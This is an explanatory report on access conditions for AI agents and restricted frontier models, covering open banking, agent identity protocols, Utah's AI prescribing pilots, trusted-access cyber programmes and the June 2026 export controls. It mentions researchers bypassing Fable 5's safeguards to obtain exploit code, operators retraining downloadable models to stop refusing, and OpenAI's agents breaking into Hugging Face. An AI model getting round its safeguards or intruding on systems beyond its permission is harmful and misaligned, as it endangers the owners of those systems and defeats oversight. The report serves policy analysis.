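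Checks also have to be cheap. If the agent sends the bank 50,000 requests a year and checking each one takes five dollars' worth of an employee's time, the checks cost 250,000 dollars a year, more than certified access is worth to the vendor. Automatic checks at a tenth of a cent each would cost 50 dollars. This favours conditions that a computer can verify, such as a valid certificate or an order limit, over conditions that need judgement, such as whether the vendor manages its risks well.

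Revoking credentials quickly limits the damage a faulty agent can do. An agent that loses $1,000 an hour will lose $168,000 if the issuer takes a week to withdraw its credential, but only about $1,000 if credentials expire every hour and the issuer has noticed the fault and does not renew it.

The vendor's expected loss from demotion must also exceed what it saves by cheating. Suppose the vendor keeps its certified access but skips the required work, saving 60,000 dollars. If the bank finds out and demotes it to registered for a year, the vendor's net gain falls from 140,000 dollars to 45,000, a loss of 95,000. Cheating then pays unless the chance of detection is above 63%. A three-year demotion would lower that threshold to 21%. Small merchants seldom faced penalties for breaking PCI DSS, so they risked little by ignoring it.

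A permanent ban would deter even more, but it could exclude a vendor for a single accident. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses this problem and reviews relevant economic models. In some, erasing old records helps because everyone would otherwise crowd towards the few traders with long, favourable histories. In a model where traders can falsify their own records, cooperation always breaks down among those who stay in the market for a long time. The bank should therefore keep its own log of the agent's actions and not rely on the vendor's.

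### Open banking in Europe

The European Union has run a system like this for bank accounts since 2019. Before then, budgeting apps often asked customers for their banking passwords and logged in as them, a practice known as screen scraping. The bank could not tell the app from the customer, and the app could see and do everything the customer could.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive divides these companies by role. An account information service, such as the budgeting app, may read balances and transactions. It must register with a national regulator but needs no minimum capital. A payment initiation service may also start payments from a customer's account, so it needs full authorisation and at least 50,000 euros of initial capital.

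Both must carry professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee, and under the European Banking Authority's formula, larger businesses generally need more cover. If a customer denies having approved a payment made through an initiation service, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If the service was responsible, it must then compensate the bank. Without insurance, a bank could have to pay for the mistakes of a start-up it never chose to deal with.

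Each company proves its role with a digital certificate from an issuer that EU governments supervise. The certificate contains the company's authorisation number, its roles and the name of its regulator. The bank's interface reads the certificate and can refuse a payment request from a company that may only read accounts. The customer must also approve access through the bank, and must normally renew that approval every 180 days for account information.

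A bank can't require a contract or set its own access conditions. It may refuse access to an authorised company only for objective reasons, such as evidence of fraud, and must report the refusal to its regulator. This legal duty to grant access is the largest difference between a bank and an ordinary private gatekeeper.

Banks had little to gain from opening access to accounts, and some made the new route awkward to use. In June 2020, the European Banking Authority published an opinion on these obstacles, which included making customers type in their own account numbers and confirm their identity more often than necessary. In the model, each obstacle lowered the value of the lawful route, making screen scraping relatively more attractive.

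Revocation can also lag, because the regulator withdraws a company's authorisation but a separate business issues the certificate, which can stay valid until that business learns of the withdrawal. A bank that checks only the certificate would let the company in. The system can still remove a whole group at once if everyone has notice. When Britain's transition out of the EU ended in December 2020, British companies lost their EU authorisations, and the European Banking Authority called for their certificates to be revoked. The British regulator let them use another type of certificate to reach accounts at British banks.

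Open banking is a good model for the purchasing agent's access to the bank, but it has a large gap because the certificate identifies only the company, not its software. An authorised company could replace a simple payment program with an AI agent, and the bank's interface would still receive the same certificate.

### How agents identify themselves today

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their network address or user-agent string. A program can fake the user-agent string, as Amazon accused Perplexity's assistant of doing. Such a disguise is harder to maintain once a website requires visitors to sign their requests.

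*HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes how a website can check an agent's signed requests. The agent's operator publishes a public key in a directory at a fixed place on the operator's website. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key and adds a line, called the Signature-Agent field, with the directory's address. The receiving website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

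The specification is still a working document and will expire in March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare already verifies these signatures for the websites it protects, according to Nati Elimelech's technical explainer *web-bot-auth*.

A signature shows who sent a request, but a dishonest operator can sign its requests as easily as an honest one. Card networks therefore add a list of agents they have approved. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that an approved agent signs a message stating whether it is browsing or buying, whether the shop already knows the customer and, optionally, how the customer will pay. The shop, or a company that runs its website, then checks the signature against Visa's registry.

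Mastercard has a similar programme called Agent Pay. These programmes have moved beyond demonstrations. Visa (2026) announced in July that AI agents were making live purchases for cardholders at participating European merchants.

Some developers prefer registries that no company controls. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, provides three. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that one gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback from its clients, and the third records whether independent checkers passed its work. The identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so someone could buy a well-reviewed identity and use it for a different agent.

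Anyone can register cheaply in ERC-8004. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) concludes that an entry there certifies only that a record exists, because one operator can create many agents and have them praise each other. It recommends making identity costly, for example by requiring operators to put down a deposit they could lose. The ladder model supports this, since a credential can persuade a bank only if careless operators find it harder to get than careful ones do.

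### Proposals for registering agents

The systems now in use mostly tell a gatekeeper who is at the door. Several proposals would also tell it who will pay if something goes wrong. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, comes closest to a ladder, with three levels of registration:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that the law can find it.
- Standard registration makes the agent a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes and brings legal protections, which are meant to attract volunteers.
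- Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and computers can read.

Werbach hopes that the information from registration would make an insurance market for agents possible, and that the system could then sustain itself without government mandates. In the ladder model, that depends on what full registration offers the vendor, who will tie up money in a bond only if the added access or protection is worth more than the bond costs. Banks and marketplaces would therefore probably have to reserve something valuable for fully registered agents.

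*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would control what an agent does after it has been given access. The paper argues that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

AULA would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. A "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms cryptographically linked to the agent, would limit the agent's authority, and software would check its actions against those terms while the agent runs. If the hospital group's instrument allowed at most 500 catheters per order, the software could stop an order for ten thousand before it reached the supplier. The hospital group could also end the agent's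 authority. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would make AULA an access condition as well as a method of control.

A computer can enforce a limit of 500 exactly, but a duty to buy at a reasonable price would be much harder to enforce because something, possibly another AI model, would have to judge what is reasonable. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture still lacks empirical validation and list its legislative basis and threat model among the open questions. The architecture would also have little control over agents whose operators never join.

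Writing a standard is now easier than getting people to adopt it. According to The Royal Gazette's *Lawyer proposes pioneering AI agent standards*, Bermuda lawyer Bourn Collier had an AI model draft, in ten minutes, a credential that ties agents to companies. By April 2026, the proposal had drawn thousands of responses online, but only one firm and two individuals had expressed interest in using it.

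| Scheme | What a gatekeeper can learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | Whose key signed the request | In use, though the specification is a draft |
| Card networks' agent programmes | Whether the network has approved the agent | In use, including live purchases |
| ERC-8004 | That a record exists, with any feedback and checks | In use |
| Werbach's three levels | Who is responsible and, at the top, whether a bond backs the agent | Proposed |
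| AULA | Who is responsible and whether an act is within the agent's authority | Proposed |

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A government can also control access. Utah decides who may prescribe medicine in the state, and since October 2026 it has let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the state grants this access in three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of each stage.

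| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

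To move up a level, the system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Nolla gains financially at each step, because physicians' time is expensive and the app costs patients as little as $4.99 a month. Moving up depends on how the system performed with real patients, unlike a certificate, which depends on tests done in advance.

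The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. If 3% of patients would suffer a serious adverse event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. By the same reasoning, seeing none among 500 patients rules out only rates above about 0.6%. In the first stage, physicians can also stop bad prescriptions, so a clean record partly reflects their work and the agreement rate is a better test of the AI.

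The last stage will catch rare mistakes slowly. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it doesn't catch mistakes that patients don't notice. These risks are tolerable for acne creams but would be much less tolerable for heart medicines.

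The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla a narrow status. It relaxes certain rules for twelve months and only for the services in the company's proposal. The state does not endorse the technology, and Nolla may not suggest otherwise in its advertising. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, so patients keep the right to sue.

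Stages can slow a system down as well as speed it up, as an earlier pilot in Utah shows. Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions there, was still in the first phase after about three months, according to the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In that phase, a practitioner must authorise every request. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, though outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities.

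In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Granting access in stages limits the harm from an early mistake, but somebody still has to decide who may authorize the first stage, and the board evidently thought the state had decided without it.

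### Who is shut out, and who controls the gate?

Small firms are most at risk from access conditions, because much of the cost of compliance does not shrink with the size of the business. Certification would give the small vendor in the model access worth 40,000 dollars but cost 60,000, so the vendor would stay at the lowest level while its larger rival moved up. It would choose certification only if the price fell below 35,000 dollars.

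Gatekeepers can lower the cost of qualifying by accepting each other's credentials. For example, a company authorised for open banking in one EU country can serve customers in the others without another authorisation. Gatekeepers can also require less proof where the risk is lower, as the directive does by requiring less capital from companies that only read accounts. These measures reduce the disadvantage but don't remove it. Some exclusion is intended, since a vendor that can't afford to test an agent probably shouldn't connect it to a hospital's bank account.

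Market power is a harder problem because a marketplace that offers its own shopping agent has a reason to set conditions that rival agents cannot meet and to call them safety rules. Those rules might be justified on safety grounds, but an outsider would find it difficult to tell a necessary test from one that only protects the marketplace's own agent, especially if the marketplace writes the test, grades it and hears the appeal. The IETF group working on signed requests has to watch for new choke points, but a technical specification can't stop a large website from accepting only the signatures it chooses.

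American legislators have proposed requiring platforms to admit outside agents, a duty similar to the one Europe places on banks. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. The draft he circulated beforehand covered platforms with more than 50 million American users a month, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. These platforms would have to admit outside agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with fees tied to cost, complexity and risk. A platform with its own agent would have to give competitors an equivalent interface.

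In return, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, agents would have to get limited and revocable authorisation from their users and keep records of their actions. NIST would identify technical standards for authentication, so a standard would again help to determine which agents get access.

The bill has not become law. Europe's experience suggests that a duty to admit would need constant enforcement, because a reluctant gatekeeper can comply on paper and still make access burdensome. "Fees tied to risk" would also cause disputes. A platform could charge uncertified agents more and attribute the difference to risk, and a small developer would have to prove otherwise.

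The last objection is that access conditions could enable surveillance. If every agent has to identify itself at every gate and every gate keeps a log, the combined records would reveal what people buy and read. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a proposal from an August workshop that would limit this. An agent would register with a third party and receive pseudonymous identifiers that work rather like licence plates. A shop could confirm that someone answerable stands behind the agent without learning who that is, and could ask for more information if the transaction were risky. A neutral party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through due process after the agent had caused harm.

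This would protect shoppers better than bank customers, because banks generally have to know who their customers are. It would also make the registry an attractive target, since anyone who breaks into it can connect the pseudonyms to names. But the alternative is often worse for privacy. Under screen scraping, customers handed over their passwords, which gave access to everything in their accounts.

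Conditions that are too strict can also backfire. Hadfield and colleagues warn that limiting agents' access to payment systems may drive them towards cryptocurrencies, which anyone can use without proving their identity and where payments are hard to reverse. In the ladder model, no bank can stop agents from bypassing its conditions this way. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly authorises them. An operator determined to evade the bank could still choose a downloadable model and train it to stop refusing.

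## What does restricted access to the most capable AI models show?

In 2026, AI companies began requiring people and organisations to qualify for access to their most capable models. They restrict access because the same skills help both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a security flaw in a hospital's ordering software can help the hospital fix the flaw or help a criminal exploit it. The company often can't tell from a request whether it comes from the hospital or the criminal, so it checks the person as well as the request.

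### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added levels for users who do more to prove that they work in cyber defence, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The programme resembles the ladder model because users who provide more proof get a more permissive AI model. One such model is GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can examine compiled software without its source code, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that a later version of GPT-5.5 let vetted users hunt for bugs and study malware.

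Both individuals and organisations may apply. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* help page, the company considers identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor presumably favours a security firm with many customers over a hospital that only wants to protect itself.

OpenAI's terms for organisations require the person who applies to show a government-issued ID. The organisation must describe its intended use and report any material change. It may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and only through its own staff. The purchasing agent's vendor could therefore test its product with such a model, but it would need OpenAI's written consent to sell the hospital group access to the model's capabilities.

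The terms leave much of the monitoring to the customer, which is responsible for everything done with its logins and must report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can demand more information, add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund, all at its "sole discretion". AI vendors usually cap their own liability to customers, but if anyone uses the customer's logins in breach of these terms, the customer must cover third parties' claims without the cap in its main contract.

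### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, instead of releasing it to the public. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House soon tried to limit the programme by opposing a plan to admit another 70 organisations. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its partners and the government. At that stage, the government had not imposed export controls on the model.

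On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that each had to meet the company's security requirements, and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The White House's objection therefore seems, at most, to have delayed the expansion.

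Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that organisations joined the preview by invitation. Others spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios.

### One model with two levels of access

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and answers. If a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, an older model answered instead. Anthropic chose to have the classifiers block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

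By December, Anthropic had largely replaced invitations with applications. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page directs security teams to the Cyber Verification Program and biologists to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on cheaper models.

| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | No special application | Security teams and life scientists |
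| What the company checks | Identity, intended use and risk | No vetting for sensitive work | Eligibility under a verification programme |
| What access unlocks | More permissive models for defensive security work | General use, with limits in risky areas | Advanced cybersecurity or biology |
| Monitoring | Customer reports misuse; OpenAI may ask for more information | Automated classifiers | 30-day data retention by default |
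| How access can end | At OpenAI's sole discretion | Under Anthropic's terms or a government order | Under Anthropic's terms or a government order |

Approval to use Mythos 5.2 makes little difference for most work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. An approved user mainly gains the ability to do the security and biology work that those safeguards block.

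### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both new models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

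Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. When a provider can't check whether users meet an access condition, the condition may exclude far more people than intended.

The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

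Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test.

Access returned in steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier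 that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

It remains unclear whether export law covers this kind of access. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, while a model used over the internet stays on American servers. The government could rely on the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. Reddie considers it debatable whether existing law extends to remote use of a model. The controls ended after 18 days without settling the question.

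There was also no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The June finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials therefore have reason to check the scoring themselves, since the companies drafting the standard include those whose products would be scored.

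### Does the government approve the partner lists?

The June letter relied on export law, but most of the government's involvement is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Developers and the government may then choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

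The order also bars interpreting these provisions as authority for a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order does not go as far as licensing, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

A request from the government can still be hard to refuse. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's announcement and a July Axios report that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and it sees the arrangement as licensing in practice. That fairly describes how it worked, because OpenAI agreed to the limits in the same month that the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market, although no published rule required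 OpenAI to wait.

Accounts conflict over Gold Eagle, a programme the White House announced on 14 July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. One of the sources said Gold Eagle would give the White House this control. The White House disputed this, and an official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and do not need government approval to release a model.

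The published documents support a narrower account of Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, coordinates checks and sets priorities for fixing them. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, treats the arrangements for testing new models as separate. The executive order provides for choosing partners jointly, so CNBC's sources could be right that officials approve partner lists but wrong about which programme this happens under.

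At a White House meeting on 4 August, leading AI companies agreed to a framework for testing models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the government's review, developers must limit their own employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

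| Measure | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Bound Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June |
| Executive Order 14409 | Directs federal agencies, not AI companies | In force |
| Framework for testing models before release | Voluntary | Agreed in August, still unpublished in September |
| Gold Eagle | Voluntary cooperation on software flaws | Operating since July |

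CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework's text was still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run their own application processes, and officials may influence decisions in ways outsiders can't see. The Commerce Department also keeps the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

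### What an approved user holds in law

An approved user normally holds a contractual permission, not a licence from the state, though people might call it a licence. If OpenAI approves the hospital group, the group may use certain models on OpenAI's conditions for as long as OpenAI allows it. OpenAI's approval does not give the group a right to test a supplier's computers without the supplier's consent, and it would not be a defence to a hacking charge.

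Export controls can add a second restriction on access. Under the letter of 26 June, Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to serve the listed organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The letter exempted Anthropic but gave the organisations no licences of their own, and they still needed Anthropic's permission to use the model. A hospital that had Anthropic's permission but was not on the list would have had no access to Mythos 5 that weekend.

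### What a refused applicant can do

OpenAI warns applicants for Trusted Access that "Approval is not automatic." In its published terms, it doesn't promise to give reasons for a refusal or to offer an appeal. A refused applicant has no Trusted Access contract to sue under, and private companies may generally choose their customers. Discrimination or competition law might help in unusual cases, but most applicants can only try again or go to a competitor.

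A user who loses access later is in a slightly better position, because American contract law generally implies a duty of good faith, although the words "sole discretion" would make a claim difficult. European banks, by contrast, have to justify refusing a payment company.

Export law provides more procedure, but it mainly protects the exporter, which would usually be the AI company rather than the hospital group. When the Commerce Department intends to refuse an export licence, it normally gives the applicant written notice, reasons as far as national security allows, 20 days to respond and an appeal within the department. The Export Control Reform Act excludes the department's decisions from the ordinary court review of federal agencies, though constitutional claims remain possible.

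The choice of trusted partners has even fewer safeguards. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. The Next Web adds that companies cannot publicly challenge classified tests and undisclosed thresholds. If the AI company and officials choose partners together in private, the hospital group might never learn which of them turned it down.

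*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of access as moving from open politics into national security. Anthropic made a related complaint in June. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Applicants to AI companies' own access programmes could reasonably ask for a similar process.

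### Stolen logins and trusted insiders

An identity check establishes who applied, but someone else may later use the login. Suppose 200 organisations each give 50 employees access, and each login has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year (invented figures). The gatekeeper should then expect ten thefts a year among the 10,000 logins. With only 50 organisations, it should expect two or three, and the chance of at least one would still be about 92%. A larger programme helps more defenders, but it also needs faster detection of stolen logins.

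Vetting does even less against an approved employee who misuses the model, because the login and the person are both genuine. Anthropic has to notice unusual requests, so by default it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. If misuse is discovered after two months, it may have much less evidence. Some approved security customers with an existing agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep that agreement for now. They may want this because their requests could reveal flaws in their own systems, which is a good reason, but the exception makes later investigation harder. Anthropic plans to solve this by running automated checks on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

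Access conditions for customers also don't control what an AI company does with its own models. No check on outside applicants would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

### Models that anyone can download

Restriction loses much of its value once an equally capable open-weight model is available, because people can use that model without having to qualify. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the June findings. In July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which matched or exceeded Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. This suggests that any lead may be short, although one benchmark does not establish equal hacking ability.

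Axios reports that the government's framework excludes open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. This makes some practical sense, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But a closed model could go through a month of review while an open model with the same abilities went through none.

Cutting off access may also push users towards the models that are hardest to control. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. For example, a foreign hospital that lost access to Fable overnight in June would have had good reason to have such a model available.

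Restricting access can still give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected from the beginning that others would soon have abilities like those of Mythos Preview. If the gap is six months, the benefit depends on how many serious flaws software makers fix, and how many hospitals install the updates, in that time. The 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found are a promising start, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it.

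### Foreign and small defenders

The June order treated a foreign security engineer at an American hospital the same as a foreign criminal. The partial reopening on 26 June covered American organisations first, although Anthropic had by then invited partners in more than fifteen countries. The hospital group's site abroad would probably have had to wait. According to Axios, it was still unclear in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

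Early access also gives some companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's launch partners, sell security products, and a rival without the model may find fewer flaws for its customers. An AI company can therefore influence which security firms succeed, even when it chooses partners for good safety reasons.

There is some support for giving small defenders access to advanced tools. In Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane argues that releasing both a guarded and a more permissive version lets more organisations, such as local water utilities, use them. The executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

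Price is probably not the main obstacle. Mythos 5.2 prices start at 8 dollars per million tokens read and 40 dollars per million written, where a token is a word or part of one. At those prices, a scan that read 200 million tokens of the hospital group's software and wrote 20 million would cost 2,400 dollars. But the hospital group would still have to pass the vetting, guard the logins, and employ someone who can tell real flaws from false alarms and repair the flaws without shutting down the wards.

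## Which route is strongest, and what happens when they combine?

Each of the five routes is strong in some respects and weak in others, so a single score would leave out most of what matters to a hospital, a vendor or a patient. An AI company can cut off a customer within an hour, but it usually owes nothing to a patient injured by the customer's software. A court can award that patient millions, though perhaps five years later.

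| | Contract | Insurance | Regulation | Courts | Access conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Those who sign | Policyholders | Everyone the law covers | The parties to a lawsuit, and others through precedent | Anyone who wants to get in |
| What triggers the consequence | A broken promise | An application, renewal or claim | A violation or a missing approval | Usually an injury and a lawsuit | A failed check at the gate |
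| Worst sanction | Termination and damages, often capped | No cover for a ruinous loss | Removal from the market, fines, sometimes prison | Damages with no contractual cap, or an injunction | Exclusion |
| Speed | Same day to suspend, years to get damages | Usually the yearly renewal | Years to pass a law, days to use it | Years | Seconds |
| Reach across borders | Along the supply chain | Through global insurers and reinsurers | Mainly one territory, further for a large market | Mainly one country | Wherever people use the system |
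| Protection of outsiders | Little | Money to pay their claims | Prevention, but seldom compensation | A right to sue | Little |
| Usual way of escape | Bargain for a low cap | Go without cover, or find a lenient insurer | Leave the market, or fall outside the definition | Settle, or have no money | Find another gate, or borrow a human's password |

### How the routes rank

Regulation binds the most people because nobody has to agree to it. Negligence law is just as broad in principle, but it affects a company only after somebody sues. Access conditions come next, since they apply to everyone who wants to use the bank's payment system, including companies the bank has never heard of. Contracts and insurance policies bind only those who sign them.

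Access conditions are the best timed to prevent harm, because the bank checks every request before the payment goes out. A regulator that approves systems in advance also acts early, but it usually checks only once. Insurers check when a customer applies or renews. A contract claim requires a breach, and a court normally requires an injury.

Governments have the heaviest sanctions, since only they can close a whole market or send someone to prison, but a small vendor may fear other sanctions more. Under the EU's AI Act, a large company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A vendor with a turnover of 2 million euros would pay at most 60,000 euros, while the injured patients in the insurance example claimed 4 million dollars.

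Access conditions are the fastest route, followed by contractual suspension. Insurers generally have to wait for renewal, because US state laws restrict mid-policy cancellation. Regulation can be very slow or very fast. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules on hiring software will apply from December 2027. But the US government used existing powers to stop Fable 5 three days after its launch. Courts are the slowest, and even their emergency orders can take months. Amazon waited four months for its injunction against Perplexity.

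Contracts and access conditions are the easiest to apply across borders. Insurance also works well across borders, as does regulation if the market behind it is large. Court rulings are the hardest to apply across borders. In the litigation over PIP breast implants, for example, French and German courts reached opposite results about the same certifier.

Courts protect outsiders best, because an injured patient can sue a vendor without having dealt with it. Regulation comes second. It can prevent the injury, but the fines normally go to the state. Insurance comes third. It gives the patient no claim, but without it a judgment against a small vendor may be worth very little. The bank's access conditions protect the bank, and most contracts protect the parties that sign them, so patients benefit only when their interests happen to coincide with those of the protected party.

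Regulation is the hardest route to escape for a company that wants to keep its customers in the regulator's territory. Court judgments are nearly as hard to escape for a company with assets, but an insolvent one can ignore them. A company can bypass an access condition, and a strong negotiator can weaken a contract. Insurance is the easiest to avoid because a vendor can go without it unless a customer, lender or law requires it, so insurers depend on the other routes for much of their power.

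### Electrical safety: insurers first, courts last

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began when electricity was a new cause of fire. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* recounts that the engineer William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago in 1893. Brady, in *129 Years*, writes that Merrill then opened a laboratory with 350 dollars' worth of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894. Trout and colleagues credit insurers with founding UL to manage the hazards of electricity.

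A laboratory could not do much while people followed different rules. By the end of the nineteenth century, the United States had more than five nationally recognised electrical standards, which PASS National calls a nightmare for manufacturers, electricians and insurers. In 1896, several national organisations drafted a common standard and sent it to more than 1,200 people and organisations in the United States and Europe. The final version became the National Electrical Code of 1897, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters, which represented the insurers, adopted it in place of its own standard. AI insurers have not adopted a common standard, and those with their own standards or tests may be reluctant to give them up.

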